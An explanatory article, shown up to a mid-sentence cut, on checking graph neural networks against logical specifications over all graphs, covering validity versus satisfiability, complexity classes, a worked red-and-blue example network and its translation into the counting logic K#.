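# Checking graph neural networks against logical specifications on all graphs: validity and satisfiability

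## What are graph neural networks, logical specifications and complexity classes?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Chemists apply GNNs to molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Other uses include recommendations in social networks, drug discovery, knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between entities) and the separation of voices in a musical score. Often the network answers a yes/no question, such as whether a molecule is toxic, and its developers may want to know that the answers always obey some rule. A logical specification is such a rule written in a formal language, exact enough to be true or false of any given input. Checking a network against a specification on every possible graph, not only on a test set, is a mathematical problem, and complexity theory measures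 how hard it is.

A graph neural network (GNN) carries out the same calculation at every node, however many nodes there are. This avoids two problems that *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2026) identifies with giving a graph to an ordinary neural network, which takes a list of numbers of fixed length. Such a list could contain, for every pair of nodes, a 1 if an edge joins them and a 0 if not. But a network built for 20-atom molecules cannot take a 21-atom one. The list also depends on the order in which the nodes are numbered, so one molecule can yield two different lists and get two different answers.

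### Graphs and the layer update

A graph consists of a non-empty finite set V of nodes and a set of directed edges, each leading from one node to another or back to the same node. A graph is undirected if every edge has a matching edge in the opposite direction. Each node has a vector of labels, which in most of the theory are 0s and 1s, one for each yes/no attribute. For example, if the labels are red and blue, a node with the vector (1, 0) is red and not blue. A pointed graph (G, v) is a graph G together with one chosen node v.

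The network starts from the label vectors and replaces them layer by layer. In the general form that Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, use, layer ℓ gives node v the new vector

$$x^{(\ell)}(v) = f\Big(W_{\text{own}}\,x^{(\ell-1)}(v) + W_{\text{out}}\!\!\sum_{u \in N_{\text{out}}(v)}\!\! x^{(\ell-1)}(u) + W_{\text{in}}\!\!\sum_{u \in N_{\text{in}}(v)}\!\! x^{(\ell-1)}(u) + W_{\text{all}}\sum_{u \in V} x^{(\ell-1)}(u) + b\Big)$$

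Here $x^{(0)}(v)$ is the label vector of v, $N_{\text{out}}(v)$ is the set of nodes that v's edges point to, and $N_{\text{in}}(v)$ is the set of nodes whose edges point to v. The four W's are weight matrices and b is a vector of constants. Each layer has its own W's and b, and training sets their values. The activation function f acts on each entry of the vector separately. Without it, any stack of layers would amount to one linear calculation.

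The types of network that matter for verification differ in which matrices are zero. If $W_{\text{all}}$ is zero in every layer, the network is local, and the vector at v after L layers depends only on nodes within L edges of v. Otherwise the network has a global readout, and even a node with no connection to v can change the answer at v. If $W_{\text{in}}$ is zero in every layer, the network is outgoing-only. Otherwise it is bidirectional. In a graph of who follows whom on social media, an outgoing-only network uses information from the accounts a user follows, and a bidirectional one also uses information from the user's followers. On undirected graphs there is no such distinction, because the two sets of neighbours are the same.

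The formula adds up the neighbours' vectors, but designers also use the maximum, minimum, mean or a weighted sum. These functions lose different information. Suppose one node has two neighbours, one of them blue, and another has four neighbours, two of them blue. The sums of the blue labels are 1 and 2, so a sum distinguishes the two nodes. The maximum is 1 for both nodes and the mean is 1/2 for both, so neither distinguishes them. Most verification results concern sums.

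Two activation functions recur. ReLU, max(0, x), replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Truncated ReLU, min(1, max(0, x)), also replaces numbers above 1 with 1. This difference determines whether a node can pass a count on to the next layer. A node that has counted 500 neighbours can pass on 500 with ReLU, but with truncated ReLU it passes on 1, the same value as if it had counted one neighbour.

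After the last layer, a node classifier compares the vector at the chosen node with a threshold. Benedikt and colleagues accept (G, v) when the first entry is at least 1/2, and note that other thresholds would not change their results. For a network A, ⟦A⟧ denotes the set of all pointed graphs that A accepts. A graph classifier gives one answer for the whole graph, typically by adding up the final vectors of all nodes and comparing the total with a threshold. For example, a node classifier can predict whether a person is worth recommending, and a graph classifier can predict whether a molecule is toxic. A node classifier can also act as a graph classifier if its last layer is only a global readout, because it then computes the same total at every node and gives every node of a graph the same answer.

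### An example network

Take graphs with two labels, red and blue, each 0 or 1, and a network with a single layer:

$$y(v) = \text{truncated ReLU}\big(\text{number of blue neighbours of } v \;-\; 2\cdot\text{red}(v)\big)$$

The network accepts (G, v) when y(v) ≥ 1. It uses truncated ReLU, and it is local and outgoing-only because "neighbours" means the nodes that v's edges point to. In the general formula, $W_{\text{own}}$ is the row (−2, 0), $W_{\text{out}}$ is the row (0, 1), and everything else is zero. The network accepts a red node if it has at least three blue neighbours, and any other node if it has at least one.

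The first graph has nodes a (red), b (red and blue) and c (blue), with edges from a to b, a to c, and c to b. The second graph adds a blue node, d, with edges to it from a and c.

| Graph | Node | Red | Blue neighbours | Before activation | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| First | b | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | reject |
| First | c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | accept |
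| Second | a | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | accept |
| Second | b | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | reject |
| Second | c | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | accept |
| Second | d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |

The new node changes the answer at a from reject to accept. At c, the count rises from 1 to 2, but y stays at 1 because the activation is truncated at 1. With plain ReLU, y would be 2.

Even for this network, small changes in the class of admissible graphs matter. If nodes may have edges to themselves, a node that is both red and blue can be one of its own three blue neighbours, so it needs only two other blue nodes instead of the three it would need without such loops.

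### What a specification looks like

A specification φ is a formula that is true or false at each pointed graph, and ⟦φ⟧ is the set of pointed graphs where it is true. We can compare ⟦φ⟧ with ⟦A⟧, which is also a set of pointed graphs. In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues give the example of a network that labels some power plants as essential. One might ask whether it labels every plant serving over a thousand users as essential, whether every plant it labels as essential has at least three substations, or whether it could ever label a wind farm with a total capacity below 12 megawatts as essential. Another of their examples is a network meant to recognize dogs. It should accept only animals, and it should be able to accept a three-legged dog, because such dogs exist.

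A simple specification for red and blue graphs is "v has at least two blue neighbours". First-order logic, the standard logic of "there is" and "for every", can express it:

$$\exists y\,\exists z\,\big(y \neq z \,\wedge\, E(v,y) \,\wedge\, E(v,z) \,\wedge\, \text{blue}(y) \,\wedge\, \text{blue}(z)\big)$$

This formula means that v has edges to two different nodes, y and z, and both are blue. The same method works for any fixed number of blue neighbours, but the formula gets longer as the number grows. For example, "at least 500 blue neighbours" takes 500 variables.

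The property "v has more red neighbours than blue ones" is different because it compares two numbers with no upper limit on either. Schwarzentruber proves that no first-order formula expresses this kind of comparison. In outline, suppose a formula did, and let r be the depth to which its quantifiers ("there is", "for every") nest. Take one graph in which v has r red and r blue neighbours, and another in which v has r + 1 red and r blue ones. With r nested quantifiers, the formula can refer to at most r nodes at a time. Any r nodes chosen in either graph can be matched in the other, because it has enough neighbours of each colour. The formula therefore has the same truth value in both graphs, although v has more red neighbours than blue ones only in the second.

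Yet a GNN with one layer can compute this property. It subtracts the number of blue neighbours from the number of red ones, applies ReLU, and accepts if the result is at least 1. A logic for specifying and describing GNNs should therefore be able to express counts and compare them. Such a logic can express that a carbon atom has twice as many hydrogen neighbours as carbon neighbours. If it can also count over the whole graph, it can express that a community contains more than twice as many animals as humans.

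### Why a test set cannot settle the question

The claim that the example network accepts every node with at least two blue neighbours is false, because the network rejects node a in the first graph, which has two. The only counterexamples are red nodes with exactly two blue neighbours, so the network passes every test on a dataset that contains none, however large the dataset is.

More data would not remove the difficulty. Suppose we add another value, t(v) = truncated ReLU(number of blue neighbours of v − 1000), to the first layer of the example network, and then add a second layer that computes truncated ReLU(y − t). If a node has at most 1,000 blue neighbours, t is 0 and the new network agrees with the original. If it has more, t is 1 and the new network rejects the node even if the original accepts it. The two networks therefore give identical answers on every graph with up to 1,000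 nodes, so even testing all of those graphs would not distinguish them. Such a test is also infeasible, because ten numbered nodes alone allow 2^120 directed graphs with two binary labels per node, or about 10^36, and ignoring the numbering reduces that by a factor of at most 3.6 million.

Testing can refute a claim about all graphs, since one counterexample is enough. It can also support a statistical claim about graphs drawn from the same source as the test set. But proving that a property holds on every graph requires an argument that covers infinitely many graphs.

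### Decidability and complexity classes

A decision problem is a yes/no question about each member of an infinite family of inputs. In GNN verification, the input is a network with all its weights written out, often together with a formula. A typical question is whether some pointed graph satisfies the formula and makes the network accept. The problem is decidable if some algorithm halts with the correct answer on every input, however long it takes. Gödel, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that some well-defined problems are undecidable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004).

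Complexity classes sort decidable problems by the resources they need as the input grows. Input size here means the written length of the network and the formula. It doesn't include the size of any graph, because the algorithm has to look for the graph itself. Input size also depends on how numbers are written. The number 1,000 takes four digits in decimal but a thousand strokes in unary (a tally), so an algorithm that takes a thousand steps is fast relative to the unary input and slow relative to the decimal one.

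P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Complexity theorists treat polynomial time as the benchmark for feasibility. Running a given GNN on a given graph takes polynomial time.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. Equivalently, NP is the class of problems that a non-deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Such an algorithm can make guesses, and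 it answers "yes" if at least one possible guess works. For GNNs, the natural thing to guess is a graph. If every "yes" answer can be shown by a small graph, the algorithm can guess that graph and run the network on it.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The running time may be exponential, since an algorithm can reuse memory.

NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP. The proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time. Problems fall into this class when, for instance, the smallest graph that settles the question can be exponentially larger than the network.

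Each class contains the ones before it. NP and NEXPTIME also have counterparts, coNP and coNEXPTIME, in which "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, have checkable proofs. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class. Whether P and NP differ was still an open question in December 2026, though nearly all specialists believe they do. Chernobrovkin and colleagues point out that NEXPTIME is provably distinct from NP, so a NEXPTIME-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm whether or not P equals NP.

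All of these are worst-case measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines an algorithm's running time at size n as the maximum over all inputs of that size, so one family of hard networks is enough to put a problem in a high class, even if the networks people train are much easier to check. Computational Complexity makes the same point about NP: P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true, work well on the instances people care about. Undecidability likewise rules out an algorithm that is right on every network, but not one that is right on many and returns no answer for the rest.

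## How do "true on every graph" and "false on some graph" differ as questions?

A formula φ is valid if it is true at every admissible pointed graph, and satisfiable if it is true at one or more. So φ is valid exactly when its negation, ¬φ, is unsatisfiable. This means we can prove that a network obeys a rule on all graphs by looking for a graph on which it breaks the rule, and finding none, as long as the search method covers every possible graph.

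An algorithm that always halts with the right answer to one question also answers the other, with yes and no swapped. The questions differ when someone else has to check the answer or when no such algorithm exists.

### Four checks

Let A be a network that classifies nodes and φ a specification. When A appears in a formula, it stands for a formula that is true at exactly the pointed graphs the network accepts. For several types of network, an algorithm can compute such a formula from the weights. Each of four claims about A and φ then reduces to whether a test formula is satisfiable.

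| Check | Claim | As sets | Test formula | The claim holds if the test formula is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | A accepts every node where φ is true | ⟦φ⟧ ⊆ ⟦A⟧ | φ ∧ ¬A | unsatisfiable |
| Necessity | φ is true at every node that A accepts | ⟦A⟧ ⊆ ⟦φ⟧ | A ∧ ¬φ | unsatisfiable |
| Consistency | A accepts some node where φ is true | ⟦φ⟧ ∩ ⟦A⟧ ≠ ∅ | φ ∧ A | satisfiable |
| Equivalence | A accepts exactly the nodes where φ is true | ⟦A⟧ = ⟦φ⟧ | (φ ∧ ¬A) ∨ (A ∧ ¬φ) | unsatisfiable |

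The names of the first three come from Chernobrovkin and colleagues. Sufficiency is a familiar kind of claim in software verification. In Hoare logic, a system for proving programs correct, {P} program {Q} means that if P is true before the program runs, Q is true when it finishes. Schwarzentruber writes sufficiency in the same notation, with φ as P, the network as the program, and "output = true" as Q.

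Some explanation methods produce a short formula meant to summarise what a trained network does. In *A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks*, Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues (2024) suggest an equivalence check to find out whether the summary is exact. The same check can compare two networks, with the second in place of φ.

A necessity check can be restated as a consistency check, because φ is necessary for A exactly when A is not consistent with ¬φ. Nunn and colleagues describe a network that should recommend a user exactly when at least one friend is a musician and at most a third of the friends play the tuba. They treat whether any recommended person lacks this property as a necessity check, and whether the network can recommend a person who lacks it as a consistency check. These are the same question, and both lead to the test formula A ∧ ¬φ.

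Specifications can also constrain numbers. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, define a validity problem that asks whether the network's output satisfies one list of linear inequalities whenever the chosen node's labels satisfy another. In their example, a network that detects bots on a social network is claimed to flag every account that sends 100 or more messages a minute. If x is the message count and y the output, with y ≥ 0.6 meaning "bot", the test formula requires that x ≥ 100, that y is the network's output, and that y < 0.6. A graph that satisfies this formula contains an account that sends at least 100 messages a minute but that the network doesn't flag.

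If the second list has several inequalities, a violation only has to break one of them, so the test formula contains an "or". Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) deal with many such cases in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*. They study Decima, a GNN that schedules jobs on a computing cluster by scoring the stages that are ready to run and picking the highest-scoring one. The rule that stage 1 always goes next requires its score to beat every other score, so one rival with an equal or higher score disproves the rule, while a proof has to rule out every rival. They also check strategy-proofness, meaning that users cannot gain by misdescribing their jobs, and their search found no violation in many cases and a counterexample in others. They checked limited sets of inputs around given job profiles, so their proofs cover only those inputs.

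### The checks on the example network

Let n be the number of blue neighbours of v, and let r be 1 if v is red and 0 otherwise. The example network accepts v when n − 2r ≥ 1. Since n and r are whole numbers, it rejects v when n ≤ 2r.

| Claim | Check | Test | Solutions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted nodes have at least one blue neighbour | Necessity | n − 2r ≥ 1 and n ≤ 0 | none | valid |
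| Accepted nodes have at least two blue neighbours | Necessity | n − 2r ≥ 1 and n ≤ 1 | n = 1, r = 0 | fails |
| Two blue neighbours suffice | Sufficiency | n ≥ 2 and n ≤ 2r | n = 2, r = 1 | fails |
| Three blue neighbours suffice | Sufficiency | n ≥ 3 and n ≤ 2r | none | valid |
| The network can accept a red node | Consistency | r = 1 and n − 2r ≥ 1 | r = 1, n ≥ 3 | holds |

The two valid claims have one-line proofs. Since r is never negative, n − 2r ≥ 1 implies n ≥ 1. Since 2r is at most 2, no node with three blue neighbours satisfies n ≤ 2r.

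The claim that accepted nodes have at least two blue neighbours fails on a graph where an unlabelled node v points to a blue node and there are no other nodes or edges. The network accepts v, which has only one blue neighbour. If nodes may have edges to themselves, a single blue node with such an edge is also a counterexample. In the previous section's first graph, node a is a counterexample to the claim that two blue neighbours are enough for acceptance. In the second graph, node a is red and the network accepts it.

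The network is equivalent to the formula "v has at least three blue neighbours, or v is not red and has at least one blue neighbour". No claim of the form "v has at least k blue neighbours" is equivalent to the network, because such a claim is necessary only if k is at most 1 and sufficient only if k is at least 3.

These results hold for directed graphs. A claim that is valid on all directed graphs is also valid on undirected ones, which are a special case. A counterexample among undirected graphs likewise refutes the claim on directed graphs, but a counterexample found among directed graphs may not be undirected. For example, the claim that the network accepts every non-red node that some blue node points to is false on directed graphs. In the second graph, the blue node c points to d, but d has no neighbours and the network rejects it. The claim is valid on undirected graphs because every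 edge runs both ways, so d would have c as a blue neighbour.

### Reachability and robustness

Papers on neural networks often use other names for the "some" and "all" questions. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) say that a network N has the output reachability property for an input condition φ and an output condition ψ if some input that satisfies φ has an output that satisfies ψ. It has the adversarial robustness property if every input that satisfies φ has an output that satisfies ψ. This is broader than the usual sense of robustness, which concerns small changes to one given input. Nunn and colleagues use the names differently in the tuba example, with "reachability" for necessity and sufficiency and "robustness" for consistency.

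Sälzer and Lange prove that an algorithm for one question gives an algorithm for the other. They show that reachability is decidable for a set of output conditions if and only if robustness is decidable for the set of their complements, with the same input conditions in both cases. The complement of an output condition is true of exactly the outputs where the condition is false.

For any N, φ and ψ, robustness with output condition ψ̄ means that every input satisfying φ has an output outside ψ. This is true exactly when no input satisfying φ has an output inside ψ, that is, when reachability with output condition ψ fails. We can therefore use a reachability algorithm to decide robustness by complementing the output condition, running the algorithm and reversing the answer. The same steps let us use a robustness algorithm to decide reachability, because complementing a condition twice gives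 back the original.

The lemma's proof is short, and Sälzer and Lange call the connection folklore. Because the lemma changes Ψ to Ψ̄, it does not make both questions decidable for the same output conditions. Suppose a network gives each class a score, and the robustness claim is that one class always scores strictly higher than all the others. The matching reachability question is whether some input produces a tie for the highest score. Sälzer and Lange show that no algorithm decides the question about ties for a certain family of graph classifiers, so by the lemma, no algorithm decides the robustness claim either.

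When the network can only accept or reject, complementing the output condition is trivial. Sufficiency of φ is robustness with the output condition "accept", so the matching reachability question is whether the network rejects some node where φ is true. Necessity of φ means that the network rejects every node where φ is false, so checking it also requires negating φ. This is easy in a logic with negation, but it can be a problem if input conditions must be lists of inequalities that all hold, because the negation of such a list is generally not another such list.

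### Complementary complexity classes

Reversing the answers of a deterministic algorithm, in which each step is fully determined by the one before, also preserves its running time and memory use. If such an algorithm decides satisfiability in polynomial time, reversing its answers gives an algorithm that decides unsatisfiability in polynomial time. The same holds for every problem in P, so P is closed under complement, meaning that it contains the complement of each of its problems.

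PSPACE is also closed under complement, for the same reason. This is less obvious for the algorithms people design for GNNs, since many of them guess parts of a graph as they go. But Savitch's theorem shows that a deterministic algorithm can solve the same problem as a guessing one with roughly the square of the memory, and the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial.

Nunn and colleagues use this closure to show that all four checks are PSPACE-complete for local, outgoing-only networks with truncated ReLU, integer weights and 0/1 labels on directed graphs. To show that the checks are as hard as any problem in PSPACE, they use two networks, one that accepts every node and one that accepts none. A formula φ is valid exactly when it is necessary for the network that accepts every node, and unsatisfiable exactly when it is sufficient for the network that accepts none. A fast algorithm for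 either check would therefore give a fast algorithm for the logic's satisfiability problem, which is PSPACE-complete.

Exchanging the answers does not work for NP, because a non-deterministic algorithm needs only one successful guess to answer "yes". Suppose such an algorithm guesses a small pointed graph and runs the example network on it to look for a violation of the claim that two blue neighbours suffice. It correctly answers that a violation exists, since one possible guess is the red node a with two blue neighbours. With the answers exchanged, it would report that the claim holds if at least one guess is *not* a violation. Most guesses are not, so it would accept a false claim. The claim holds only if every guess fails, and a non-deterministic algorithm has no direct way to establish that.

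Complexity results for the "all" checks often name coNP or coNEXPTIME rather than NP or NEXPTIME, because nobody knows whether NP and NEXPTIME are closed under complement. For quantized networks with ReLU and a global readout, on directed graphs with quantized labels, Chernobrovkin and colleagues prove that consistency is NEXPTIME-complete, while sufficiency and necessity are coNEXPTIME-complete. If the graphs may have at most N nodes, with N written in unary, the classes become NP and coNP. The same distinction applies to a network without a separate specification. Benedikt and colleagues show that it is NEXPTIME-complete to decide whether a local, outgoing-only ReLU network with rational weights accepts some node of some directed graph with 0/1 labels. Deciding whether it rejects every node of every such graph is therefore coNEXPTIME-complete.

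A deterministic algorithm that decides one question also decides the other in the same time, so the "all" checks don't take longer. NP and coNP differ in which answer, yes or no, has a short proof.

### Evidence for each answer

To disprove a claim about every graph, it is enough to give one graph and a node where the claim fails. Anyone who has the network and the specification can check this counterexample by running the network on the graph and evaluating the formula at that node. The check does not depend on how the graph was found or whether the tool that found it has bugs.

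No single graph can prove that a claim holds on every graph. The one-line proofs for the example network are easy to check, but they are short because the network is tiny. When graphs are limited to at most N nodes, deciding sufficiency is coNP-complete. If every true sufficiency claim in this version had a polynomial-length proof checkable in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, and most complexity theorists expect that they differ. Particular networks may still have short proofs. Without one, a person who is told that a claim holds has to trust the tool, repeat its work or check a very long record of it.

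This difference affects how VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, judges answers, because the organisers generally do not know the right ones in advance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that when two tools disagree, the one claiming a violation is judged correct only if it supplies a counterexample that passes the organisers' check. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. A tool that wrongly reports "holds" therefore risks the penalty mainly when another tool finds a counterexample.

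Even rerunning a counterexample may not settle whether it is valid, because many verifiers reason as if the network computed with exact real numbers, whereas the organisers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's constraints by a small margin. As a result, one tool could correctly prove that no counterexample exists, another could submit an input that satisfied only the loosened constraints, and both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input has to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample no longer counts against tools that answered "holds". Very close to the boundary, the verdict can still depend on the software that runs the network, so rerunning a counterexample confirms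 it only for the arithmetic used.

A counterexample can also be too large to rerun. Schwarzentruber gives a formula in modal logic that only very large graphs satisfy. Modal logic describes a node through its neighbours. The formula requires the chosen node to have one neighbour with label p₁ and one without. Each of these must have one neighbour with p₂ and one without, and must have the same value of p₁ as all its own neighbours. The pattern continues with one new label per level. With m labels, the last level must contain a node for each of the 2^m combinations, which is more than a trillion nodes when m = 40. The length of the formula grows only with about the square of m.

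Nunn and colleagues show how to turn any formula of this kind into a network of polynomial size that accepts exactly the nodes where the formula is true. For m = 40, the claim that this network accepts no node is false, but the smallest counterexample is too large to store. An algorithm with polynomial memory can still establish that a counterexample exists, because it can build the tree one branch at a time and erase each branch before starting the next.

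### Searching when no algorithm decides the question

The two questions differ most for networks whose satisfiability is undecidable. Local bidirectional networks with ReLU are an example, even with rational weights and 0/1 labels.

We can always search for a violation by testing every node of every graph with one node, then every graph with two nodes, and so on. If the claim is false, the search eventually reaches a finite graph with a node where it fails. If the claim is true, the search never ends, so while it is still running we can't tell whether there is a violation left to find.

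Any tool that never proves a false claim about these networks must leave some true claims unproved, however long it runs. Suppose instead that a tool eventually proved every true claim and never proved a false one. One could then alternate its steps with those of the search for violations. If a claim were true, the tool would eventually prove it, and if it were false, the search would eventually find a violation. Together they would decide whether any given claim is true on every graph, which is impossible.

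Searching for violations requires a way to list the admissible graphs, so they must be finite and their labels must come from a list. It also requires a way to test each graph in finite time, which means computing the network's answer exactly and evaluating the specification. Benedikt and colleagues use labels of 0 or 1, rational weights and computable activation functions, so their setting meets these requirements for any specification that can be evaluated on a finite graph.

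Sälzer and Lange allow any real number as a label, so the graphs can't all be listed. For their ReLU networks, it is still enough to search the graphs with rational labels, which can be listed, if the weights are rational and the input and output conditions are linear inequalities with rational coefficients. For a fixed set of edges, ReLU divides the possible labels into finitely many regions, and the output is a linear function of the labels within each region. A region that contains a violation therefore also contains one with rational labels. This argument fails for the sigmoid activation function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If a network just applies the sigmoid to a node's label x, its output is exactly 1/3 only when x = −ln 2, which is irrational, so the search would never reach that label.

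First-order logic is one-sided in the same way on finite graphs. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the first-order formulas valid on finite structures. If infinite structures are also allowed, a procedure can list the valid formulas, because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that each has a proof.

Listing graphs is practical only for the smallest sizes. The previous section's modified network rejects every node with more than 1,000 blue neighbours, so the claim that three blue neighbours suffice is false for it. In principle, the search is certain to find a counterexample, but the smallest one has 1,001 nodes.

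### Ways to misread an answer

Solvers report SAT when they find a way to satisfy the formula and UNSAT when they prove that none exists. In VNN-COMP, the formula describes counterexamples, so SAT means that the network violates the property and UNSAT means that the property holds. SAT and UNSAT have the same meanings in checks of sufficiency, necessity and equivalence. In checks of consistency, SAT is the desired result.

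A user can easily submit the property itself by mistake, instead of its negation. Suppose someone asks a solver whether the formula "if v has at least two blue neighbours, then the network accepts v" is satisfiable. The solver may answer SAT and return node d of the second graph, which satisfies the formula trivially because it has no blue neighbours. This answer shows only that the formula is true at one node, but the user could mistake it for confirmation that the formula is true on every graph, which is false.

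A claim can also hold only because nothing meets its condition. Suppose the example network accepted only nodes with y ≥ 2. Truncated ReLU never exceeds 1, so the network would accept nothing, and every necessity claim about it would hold, even the claim that all accepted nodes have a million blue neighbours. Similarly, every sufficiency claim holds when no graph satisfies φ. Sälzer and colleagues give the example of requiring that three times the number of neighbours equals ten. If φ included this requirement, every network would pass the sufficiency check. Testing whether the network accepts any node and whether φ is satisfiable catches these cases.

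A dog classifier that rejects everything passes the check that it accepts only animals, but fails the consistency check that it can accept a three-legged dog. A single odd graph is enough to pass a consistency check, so the check must be worded carefully. Chernobrovkin and colleagues' formula for the three-legged dog requires *at most* three legs, so a classifier could pass by accepting an animal with no legs. To test for exactly three legs, the formula must also require *at least* three.

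Benedikt and colleagues call a network universally satisfiable if there is a graph in which it accepts every node. For example, a bot detector has this property if there is a social network in which it flags every account. The combination of "there is a graph" and "for every node" makes this a different problem from satisfiability, which requires one accepted node in one graph, and from validity, which requires the network to accept every node of every graph. For local, outgoing-only ReLU networks on directed graphs with 0/1 labels, Benedikt and colleagues settle the complexity of satisfiability but leave open whether universal satisfiability is decidable.

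The example network is universally satisfiable, since it accepts both nodes of a graph in which two blue nodes point to each other. A two-layer network that accepts a node v if v is not blue and has a blue neighbour can accept some nodes of a graph but never all of them, because whenever it accepts v, it rejects v's blue neighbour.

A tree with edges leading from the root towards the leaves is enough to show that the example network accepts some node. But a finite tree can't show that it accepts every node, because a leaf has no neighbours and the network rejects it. If the network accepts every node of a finite graph, each node must have an edge to a blue node, and following these edges eventually leads back to a node already visited. Every such graph therefore contains a cycle, so a search restricted to trees would not find any of them.

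## How is a trained network turned into a logical formula?

To write a test formula such as φ ∧ ¬A, we need a formula that is true at exactly the pointed graphs the network A accepts. Whether one exists depends on the logic. For example, many networks have no equivalent formula in first-order logic.

### What first-order logic can describe

Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, worked out which first-order properties a local network can compute on undirected graphs where each node has one colour. The answer is graded modal logic, which describes a node by its own labels and by how many of its neighbours have some property. Its formulas are the labels themselves and whatever we can build from formulas φ and ψ in the forms

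$$\neg\varphi, \qquad \varphi \wedge \psi, \qquad \Diamond^{\geq k}\varphi$$

The formula ◇^≥k φ is true at v if φ is true at k or more neighbours of v. Formulas can be nested, so ◇^≥1 ◇^≥3 blue means that some neighbour of v has at least three blue neighbours. The example network is equivalent to the formula (◇^≥3 blue) ∨ (¬red ∧ ◇^≥1 blue).

Barceló and colleagues show how to build a local network for any graded modal formula. Conversely, they prove that graded modal logic can express any first-order property that a local network computes, whatever functions the network uses to aggregate and combine vectors. This is because a local network with L layers gives the same output at a node v as at the root of the tree made of all paths of length up to L that start at v. By a theorem of Martin Otto, any first-order formula that depends only on this tree has an equivalent in graded modal logic.

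Local networks therefore cannot compute some simple first-order properties, such as "the graph contains a node with no neighbours", since that node may not be connected to v. A global readout removes this limit. Barceló and colleagues prove that networks with readout can compute every property in C², the logic that allows only two variables but has quantifiers of the form "there are at least k". They left open whether such networks can compute any other first-order properties, and *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (2025) shows that they can. One of its examples is the property of belonging to an undirected graph that encodes a strict linear order. *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (2026) shows that, on graphs of bounded degree, the expressive power of these networks exactly matches that of GML^∃, an extension of graded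 modal logic that can also express what exists elsewhere in the graph.

The 2020 theorem has two gaps for verification. First, it covers only networks whose property is first-order, which excludes even a network that accepts v when v has more red neighbours than blue ones. Trained layers routinely make comparisons of this kind, because they usually give some labels positive weights and others negative ones. Second, as Nunn and colleagues point out, the proof is non-constructive, so it shows that a formula exists without giving a way to compute it from the weights.

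Both gaps disappear if the logic includes some arithmetic. *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) describes how researchers used such logics to obtain complete one-to-one matches between networks and formulas, without restricting them to first-order properties.

### A logic that counts neighbours

The logic K#, from Nunn and colleagues, has formulas, which are true or false at a node, and expressions, which have integer values. The simplest expressions are the integers and, for any formula φ, $1_\varphi$ and #φ. At a node v, $1_\varphi$ is 1 if φ is true at v and 0 if not, and #φ is the number of v's neighbours where φ is true. Adding two expressions, or multiplying one by an integer, gives another expression.

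The simplest formulas are the labels and the inequalities ξ ≥ 0, where ξ can be any expression. "Not" and "or" build longer formulas from these. Expressions and formulas can contain each other, nested to any depth. As in the example network, neighbours are the nodes that v's edges point to. Other comparisons are shorthand for inequalities of the form ξ ≥ 0, so #red > #blue stands for #red − #blue − 1 ≥ 0.

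K# contains graded modal logic, because ◇^≥k φ is just #φ ≥ k. It can also express proportions. The tuba rule from the previous section becomes

$$(\#\text{musician} \geq 1) \wedge (\#\top \geq 3 \times \#\text{tuba})$$

where ⊤ is a formula that is always true, so #⊤ is the total number of friends.

### From layers to nested formulas

The example network has this formula in K#:

$$\psi := \#\text{blue} - 2 \times 1_{\text{red}} \geq 1$$

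The formula ψ copies the network's weights and acceptance threshold. To check whether having at least two blue neighbours is sufficient for acceptance, we test whether (#blue ≥ 2) ∧ ¬ψ is satisfiable.

Now add a second layer that accepts a node when the first layer has accepted at least two of its neighbours. It computes truncated ReLU(s − 1), where s is the sum of the neighbours' y values. Since y is 1 at the nodes where ψ is true and 0 at all others, s equals #ψ, and the formula for the two-layer network is

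$$\#\big(\#\text{blue} - 2 \times 1_{\text{red}} \geq 1\big) \geq 2$$

The formula now counts a node's edges to nodes that satisfy the first layer's formula. In the second graph of the first section, the first layer accepts a and c. No node has edges to both, so the two-layer network rejects every node. If we add a node e with edges to a and c, the network accepts e.

The same method works for any local, outgoing-only network with truncated ReLU, integer weights and 0/1 labels. Let $\varphi_{0,k}$ be the k-th label. For entry j of the vector at layer ℓ, Nunn and colleagues define

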